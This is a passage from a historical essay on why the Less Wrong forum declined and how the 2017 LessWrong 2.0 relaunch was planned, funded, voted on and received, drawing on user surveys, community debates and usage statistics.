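The surveys are better evidence about the site itself. Of those who answered in 2016, 84.6% had not commented on Less Wrong in the past year, and only 24 people had commented more than once a week. Yet 668 people said they had never left, nearly twice as many as called themselves active on the site. The organiser thought they had taken the question to be about the community rather than the site. Many people clearly moved elsewhere, but nobody knows how many stopped taking part altogether, since they were the least likely to fill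 in a survey.

### A few writers who could not be replaced

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that people gather wherever someone reliably writes very well, and very few people can. One long-time user argued that once Yudkowsky had stopped writing for the site and Alexander had moved to his own blog, readers followed Alexander.

Good evidence supports this. Ten titles got five or more mentions as favourite posts in the 2014 survey. Yudkowsky wrote seven of them and Alexander wrote three. Pageviews also fell by a fifth between October 2012 and October 2013, which fits the timing of Alexander's departure fairly well.

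The theory fits Yudkowsky's departure less well. He finished most of the Sequences in 2009, and traffic kept growing for three more years while Luke Muehlhauser and others wrote popular posts. The site could evidently survive the loss of its main author as long as others were willing to take over, so the theory is incomplete without an explanation of why later writers preferred to publish elsewhere. In the 2016 survey, people who had left but would consider returning mostly said they needed something worth reading. The theory would predict that answer, but former users of any dying website would probably say the same.

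### Embarrassment, and a reputation that fed on itself

Alexander (2017) gave his own account in eight points in an August Reddit comment, *Comment on 'A history of the rationality community?'*. His first point was that Yudkowsky had held the site together by making decision theory, metaphysics and self-help feel like parts of one philosophy. When other people wrote about them separately, readers wondered why they were looking at a bulletin board full of subjects they didn't care about.

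Yudkowsky was also good at being unusual enough to be interesting without seeming like a crank. Most other writers came across as either too conventional or too strange, so somebody complained whatever they posted. The subjects made this worse, because AI, self-help and the failings of universities all attract actual cranks. Some members had begun to sound like parodies of the community, and others were embarrassed to be associated with them. Alexander thought the site was trying to please both engineers with doctorates and clever, lonely 14-year-olds, who had little in common.

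Alexander also blamed the fear of posting in Main, Eugine_Nier's abuse of the voting system, and the loosely enforced norm against politics, which let campaigners from the left and right keep turning up. Less Wrong then got a reputation as a bad place to publish. Established writers went elsewhere, and newcomers who hadn't heard about the reputation wrote more of what remained, which confirmed it. He expected attempts at revival to fail if they tried to break that cycle without dealing with the problems that had started it.

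This cycle would explain why a slow decline became a fast one, and why people who still liked each other and wanted to discuss the same subjects stopped doing so on the site. The argument about users' age is weaker. In the 2014 survey the median respondent was 26, and three-quarters were at least 22. Teenagers may have written more than their share of the posts, but they made up less than half of the audience.

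The survey answers give the theory some support. In the 2016 survey, people could write in what had been wrong with Less Wrong at its peak, and the organiser sorted the answers by hand. The most common complaints about the site's thinking were narrow scholarship (20 answers), arrogance (16), too much theory (14) and lack of rigour (14). Ten people called it a personality cult. These numbers are very small for a survey of 3,083 people, and the organiser warned that his categories were rough. Still, a careful writer might not want to be associated with a site that some people found arrogant and narrow in its scholarship.

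Oliver Habryka, who led the programming of the relaunched site, was less worried about the embarrassing posts. He compared them to undergraduates' ideas for reforming physics or ending political corruption. He thought beginners have to say naive things and hear why they are wrong, and that the old site's mistake was showing those attempts to everyone. He seems right about beginners, but an established writer may not care that the weak essays next to their own come from people who are still learning.

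### Leaving because it worked

A more flattering explanation is that Less Wrong succeeded. It had urged people to work on the dangers of AI, improve their own lives and build communities, and those who took this most seriously had less time to post. A commenter on the 2014 charts wondered whether a site that taught "winning" was bound to destroy itself, because people whose lives improve spend less time debating online. According to LessWrong's history page, many core members stopped posting around 2013 as the Bay Area community grew and other projects took more of their time. By then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had enough supporters that Yudkowsky could return to research.

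This explanation fits the early figures: posts fell while readership held up, as one would expect if a few busy people stopped writing. But it can't account for most of the readers who left. Only 109 respondents to the 2014 survey had been to a CFAR workshop, and two-thirds had never attended a meetup. The share who called themselves effective altruists, 28%, had barely changed in a year. The explanation also doesn't show why new writers failed to replace the old ones.

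### Hostile comments and ideological newcomers

Some users blamed the tone of the discussion. One wrote in 2014 that commenting had once felt like "cooperative mutual discovery" and now felt more like defending a position. The same user said people had always been blunt and picked at details, but they used to care more about finding the right answer than about winning. In 2016, "unwelcoming" tied for the most common complaint about the community, with 12 answers.

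The same user offered a reason to doubt this impression. People join a site when it happens to suit them, so even if it changes at random, they will usually feel later that it has got worse. Others remembered the change differently. One commenter in 2017 thought the site had become dull because it had lost the people who enjoyed arguing with each other. Both accounts could be true if friendly arguments had given way to unfriendly ones, but nobody has measured that. There is better evidence that mass downvoting drove some people away, although the first known complaints about it date from 2013, two years after the number of posts began to fall.

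Others blamed newcomers with political causes. Neoreaction, a far-right, anti-democratic movement, gained some followers among Less Wrong's users, and one popular author deleted his account and became more involved in the movement. But only 29 of the 1,503 respondents to the 2014 survey called themselves neoreactionaries. A few people can still do a lot of harm, as Eugine_Nier showed, and readers may have noticed the neoreactionaries out of proportion to their numbers.

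By 2016, though, a larger share of the complaints were about a takeover by the left, which the organiser took to refer mainly to effective altruism. People could find the site less pleasant whichever side they thought had taken over. Political conflict may well have hurt Less Wrong in its later years, but it probably didn't start the decline. The ban on politics may also have hurt the site, since it was one of Alexander's reasons for starting his own blog.

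### Nobody in charge

In November 2016, as a drive to revive the site began, Alexandros, whose data was used in the 2014 charts, complained about "Eliezer's ghost". He said Yudkowsky had set the culture, written the central texts and then left without admitting that his experiment had failed. As far as Alexandros knew, Yudkowsky still owned the site and could veto changes. The banner carried three organisations' logos, but the site didn't explain which was in charge or who the moderators were. Alexandros thought a part-time development team was only slightly better than none, because if there were no team, somebody would be more likely to step in. He wanted a single leader with clear authority and a public handover from Yudkowsky.

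Habryka agreed, and in September 2017 his main explanation was that nobody had the motivation, authority and resources to fix the site's problems, most of which somebody could have fixed years earlier. He argued that any online forum tends to get worse, so people should ask "why should it have succeeded?" rather than why it declined. Adding a way to post links to other sites had required three weeks of getting permissions, then hiring a contractor who first had to understand the old code. Habryka said he could build the same feature on the new code in an afternoon. He had also put off working on Less Wrong for months because he vaguely hoped that another project, Arbital, would solve its problems.

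This theory explains better than the others why faults that everyone knew about lasted so long. It explains the timing less well, because part-time developers had run the software since 2009, including the three years in which the site grew fastest. The site may have grown in those years because Yudkowsky was still around to make decisions and there were enough good writers for people to put up with a badly run site. Habryka was also asking people to support a new team with clear authority, so he had reason to prefer the explanation that the site had lacked one.

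None of these theories explains the sharp fall after March 2015 well. The end of the Harry Potter novel may have contributed. About a quarter of respondents in both the 2014 and 2016 surveys had found Less Wrong through the novel, and once it ended, readers had no new chapters to discuss. Anyone who still came to the site through the novel in 2016 found very few people writing there.

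## The 2017 relaunch and what it changed

Matthew Graves, who posted as Vaniver, made the first serious proposal to relaunch Less Wrong in December 2015. *LessWrong 2.0* (2015) argued that users should either agree on a plan to revive the site or stop all posting and keep it as an archive. Graves had asked many of the writers who had left whether they would come back if everyone returned at once, and all who answered were interested. MIRI and Trike Apps were willing to fund changes. Even so, he leaned towards the archive, comparing Less Wrong to a booster rocket that had done its job for MIRI and could now drop away. One reader replied that he liked having essays, discussion and meetups in one place, and probably wouldn't bother with several replacements.

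The site stayed open, and people kept making plans for it. In September 2016, *Less Wrong 2016 strategy proposal* (Elo and Deku-shrub 2016) listed activities the site should encourage, including meetups, upkeep of the wiki and "smart discussions with smart people". Two days after the page went up, Elo removed an item about a public-facing blog, saying it wasn't really a goal. A separate document, summarised in *Lesswrong Potential Changes*, proposed a new home page, tags, a new karma system and a process for welcoming newcomers. The ideas were mostly sensible, and several reappeared in the relaunch.

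Some people were instead waiting for Arbital, a web platform for explaining and debating ideas. Alexandros, the critic of "Eliezer's ghost", thought hints of help from Arbital did harm, because he would make the same kind of vague promises if he wanted to delay change for a few more years. Arbital's plan failed, but the relaunch team later took some inspiration from it and intended to copy its polls, in which readers estimate how likely something is.

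### Salamon's case for a single conversation

On 27 November 2016, Salamon (2016), in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, gave the revival its main argument:

1. The world faces a deadly puzzle, and needs unusually good thinking to survive it.
2. The rationality community and its allies have a real chance of helping.
3. To do so they must think together, so that each person's work builds on what others have done. The subject is AI safety, but also everything around it, including how to think.
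4. That is easier in one conversation, where people share terms, rely on arguments already established, and have to answer or accept corrections.
5. A conversation like this needs a set of writings that everyone in it can be expected to have read.
6. Less Wrong used to provide this, and nothing had replaced it. Five rationalists in a room could no longer assume they had all read the same posts.

The second step is the most doubtful. Salamon's evidence for it was that AI risk had become fairly respectable, with much of the credit going to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the people around them. That is an achievement, but persuading others that a problem matters is different from solving it. The last three steps don't depend on the second, though, because any group that wants to accumulate knowledge needs a place where its corrections will last.

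She also saw why nobody was providing such a place. Most of the benefit of a shared conversation goes to people other than the writer, so writers who consider only their own interests will contribute too little. She therefore asked people to treat posting on Less Wrong as a civic duty, and promised to post more herself.

The strongest objection was that good writers prefer their own blogs. Alexandros thought this doomed any community blog, and wanted a site that collected links to other people's work. Another commenter said that copying posts to Less Wrong could hurt a small blogger. Search engines might rank the Less Wrong copy first and treat the original as spam, and readers who expected to find everything on Less Wrong would have no reason to follow the blog. A link sends readers to the author instead. Graves had made the related point in 2015 that a journalist can link to a one-person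 blog without seeming to endorse everyone else who posts there.

Even if the objection is right, a single conversation would still be valuable. But an appeal to duty seems like a weak way to get one, because the best writers, whose participation mattered most, had the most to lose by moving.

At first the appeal worked. Salamon's post drew 365 comments, and the blogger Sarah Constantin published a companion piece the same day. But a review about a month later, *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1*, describes only "a week or two of heavy-activity by some old timers". The graphs in *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* end with a rise in visits and pageviews that is small compared with the fall since 2012. Administrators had switched off downvoting four days after Salamon's post, and Graves thought the effort might have faltered because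 this was the administrators' best answer to the abuse. Another user was reluctant to publish on Less Wrong because outsiders didn't respect it, and said the same had been true two years earlier.

### A team with authority and money

In the comments on Salamon's post, users proposed making Graves "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title from open-source software for the person with the final say. He would set norms, decide on changes and raise money. Some wanted to consider other candidates, and one asked where his authority would come from and whether he would own the domain name. By September 2017 Habryka regarded the matter as settled, because Graves had the community's backing and the two of them had won over the organisations with a stake in the site.

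Graves had already decided that the old code was not worth repairing. In the January discussion he gave an "optimistic estimate" of two weeks until the team could start moving the database, and asked what multiplier he should apply to his optimism. The work took much longer, and the public did not see the new site until that September.

The main change in between was that somebody worked on the project full-time. Habryka joined in 2017 and spent most of the four months before September programming, and he also interviewed dozens of users. Ben Pace helped him run the project and was soon full-time too. Raymond Arnold did part-time web development, and Graves gave part-time support from MIRI. Eric Rogstad helped design the software's architecture, and Harmanas Chopra helped build the karma system.

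The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, gave the project $80,000, and Rogstad gave $10,000. One programmer had told Salamon's readers that the project would take about a year of full-time work and cost at most $100,000, and the donations came close to that amount. Others had hoped that volunteers could do the work in their spare time.

The project legally belonged to CFAR, which handled the accounting and let donors claim tax relief. Graves had earlier talked about creating a new organisation with Less Wrong as its main project. One user had also wanted some distance from CFAR, which had its own priorities and might neglect the site.

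### What the team planned and what it had built

Habryka set out the design in September 2017, a few days before the site opened to the public. Most of it answered a particular complaint about the original:

| Fault in the original site | Remedy | State in mid-September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors were afraid to post in Main | Posts start on the author's own page, and moderators or high-karma users can promote them to the front page | Planned |
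| Discussion showed the newest posts first | The front page ranks posts by both votes and age | Planned |
| Good essays dropped out of sight | Any user can collect posts into a sequence, which others can vote and comment on | Built |
| Readers could not follow only the best work | Moderators choose about three posts a week, which readers can get by email | Planned |
| Writers had moved to their own blogs | The site copies new posts automatically from a writer's blog | Built |
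| Sockpuppets distorted the voting | Moderators can cancel an account's past and future votes, and see who upvoted a post and which internet address an account uses | Under construction |
| A newcomer's vote counted as much as a veteran's | Votes gain weight with karma | Built |

The personal pages were the main answer to Scott Alexander's complaint about embarrassing posts. A beginner could publish something naive for a few followers, and only promoted posts would reach everyone. Authors also no longer had to judge whether an essay was good enough for Main.

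Automatic copying dealt with part of the objection about blogs. Elizabeth, who wrote *Aceso Under Glass*, could tag a post on her own site to make its full text appear on LessWrong 2.0. This saved her from posting twice, but did not solve the problems of search rankings or lost subscribers. The team also planned to let trusted authors moderate the comments on their own posts, as they already could on a blog or Facebook. One well-known blogger said that posting on LessWrong 2.0 would probably be too unpleasant to be worth it without some such protection from political arguments in the comments.

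One reader thought the team was building for existing rationalists when it should be testing the site on biologists, psychologists and government advisers. The reader objected to calling a planned group of volunteer moderators the "Sunshine Regiment", and to references to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which the front page featured alongside the Sequences and a collection of Alexander's essays. Habryka replied that online communities fail more often because they are boring than because they are weird, and that surveys showed how many users the novel had brought in. People whom the novel put off would not have taken the surveys, so the results don't rebut the criticism.

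### How weighted voting worked

On the original site every vote counted as one point. Under the first rule on LessWrong 2.0, a vote's weight was the logarithm, to base 5, of the voter's karma:

weight = log₅(karma)

A user with 25 karma had a weight of 2, since 5² = 25. With 125 karma the weight was 3, and with 625 it was 4. Each extra point of weight took five times as much karma as the last, so veterans had more influence than newcomers, but not enough to make newcomers' votes negligible.

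Weighting votes by karma gave only limited protection against sockpuppets, and the main defence was the moderators' power to cancel votes. One account with 250 karma had a weight of about 3.4, but ten accounts with 25 karma each had a combined weight of 20, so a cheater did better by splitting their karma. Those ten accounts could outvote a user with 625 karma by 20 to 4, compared with 10 to 1 on the old site, so the new rule only halved their advantage.

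Habryka was also experimenting with "eigenkarma", based on PageRank, the method behind Google's early search rankings. A user's votes would count for more if trusted users had upvoted that user, and those users' trust would in turn depend on upvotes from other trusted users. Although this definition is circular, the weight of each user's votes can be calculated with linear algebra.

Ilya Shpitser, a long-time user, objected that a circle of friends could all gain influence by upvoting one another, and that any fixed formula encourages people to exploit it. Habryka called PageRank an extraordinary success. Shpitser answered that Google now depended on a secret, constantly changing method and on staff who looked for cheats, and a former Google employee recalled that PageRank had hardly mattered there even a decade earlier. Another commenter pointed out that a small forum could adjust its rules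 too, and faced much weaker attackers.

Graves thought most of the benefit came from having votes at all, a little more from simple weights, and almost none from a cleverer formula. He was probably right about ordinary voting, but Shpitser's objection applies to simple weights too. Moderators can cancel the votes of one person with ten accounts, but ten real people who always upvote each other may have broken no rule.

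Another complaint in the comments on *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* was that karma rewards quantity. Someone who writes 625 comments scoring +1 each gets as much weight as someone who writes 25 scoring +25 each. A defender of the system said this was deliberate, because it made new sockpuppets slow to build up.

### From beta to lesswrong.com

The team first ran a closed beta at a temporary address, lesserwrong.com, which was registered on 30 May 2017 according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The beta site held a copy of the old posts and comments. Graves then announced, in *LW 2.0 open beta starts 9/20*, that anyone could create an account from 20 September. The original site kept running alongside the new one.

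Graves had promised veteran users a vote on whether the new site should take over lesswrong.com. Six months later, on 11 March, he opened it in *Leaving beta* (2018) to everyone who had at least 1,000 karma when the team first announced the vote. The move would not happen if more than half of the votes were against it.

The vote was between the relaunch and a static archive. Keeping the old site as it was wasn't an option, because Trike was having trouble applying security updates to the old code and wanted to stop maintaining it. Graves also worried that newcomers who followed a link to one of the Sequences would look at the recent discussion, find it disappointing and leave.

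Some users wanted a third option, "migrate later". One called the new comment editor "unacceptably broken" because it turned underscores in pasted web addresses into italics, which broke the links. Meetup organisers worried about losing the old site's sidebar, which listed upcoming meetups beside every page. Lesswrong.com was still the largest source of newcomers to the San Francisco group. The new design avoided sidebars so that readers could concentrate on one thing, and its meetup pages were only just working.

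The vote closed on 18 March. Of the 376 veterans who could vote, 102 chose to migrate and 15 chose the archive, according to the *LW migration announcement* (2018). Migration won 87% of the votes cast but had the support of only 27% of those eligible, because more than two-thirds did not vote. The team scheduled the switch for 7 p.m. Pacific time on 22 March 2018, when lesswrong.com would begin pointing to its server instead of Trike's. Old links would redirect to the new pages, and users would keep their karma.

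### What recovered and what did not

One reader of the 2018 graphs of posts and comments found it curious that the relaunch had made so little difference. Habryka replied that the relaunch's effect was clear in the team's own graphs, but agreed that its effect on the number of comments was fairly small. Karma had risen sharply, but mostly because heavier votes are worth more points, so totals from before and after the relaunch are not comparable.

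*Data Analysis of LW*, a study by the team from May 2019, puts the number of people posting each month at about 75% of its historical level. More new users were voting and reading while logged in than ever before. The median post length had doubled from about 500 words to about 1,000, roughly the length of an article in the old Main.

Comments recovered much less than essays did. New people had started commenting again, but the total was still far below its old level. The analyst suspected that users now had their casual conversations on Facebook and other social media, and came to LessWrong 2.0 for something else. The shortfall matters for Salamon's argument, which was about people replying to and correcting each other.

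New users also tended not to stay. About 30% returned in the first month, as before, but only about 5% were still coming back after three months, down from about 20%. The analyst had little confidence in these figures. Some old users had probably opened new accounts, which would make the site seem better at attracting newcomers than it was.

It is hard to tell how much the new design contributed to the recovery. The numbers began to rise in September and October 2017, when the open beta began, but on 28 October the site also started publishing Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which the team had requested to attract readers. The return of the site's most popular author might have raised the numbers on the old software too, although it would not explain why people were still posting 18 months later.

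### What is left of the original site

The old posts and comments moved to the new site, and people still use them. On 2 May 2026, for example, a commenter linked to *LessWrong 2.0*, the 2015 post in which Graves had leaned towards ending comments. The comment was in a user's "shortform", a space for brief thoughts that in 2017 Habryka had not yet worked out how to build. Some things did get lost in the move. Before the switch, one user noticed that the questions and results of old polls had disappeared.

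The site no longer runs on the Reddit-derived software. CEA's *EA Forum 2.0 initial announcement* announced that the new LessWrong code would also run the effective altruism movement's forum, whose existing technology was due to reach the end of its life in 2018. Habryka's team, which began as a project inside CFAR, took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021.
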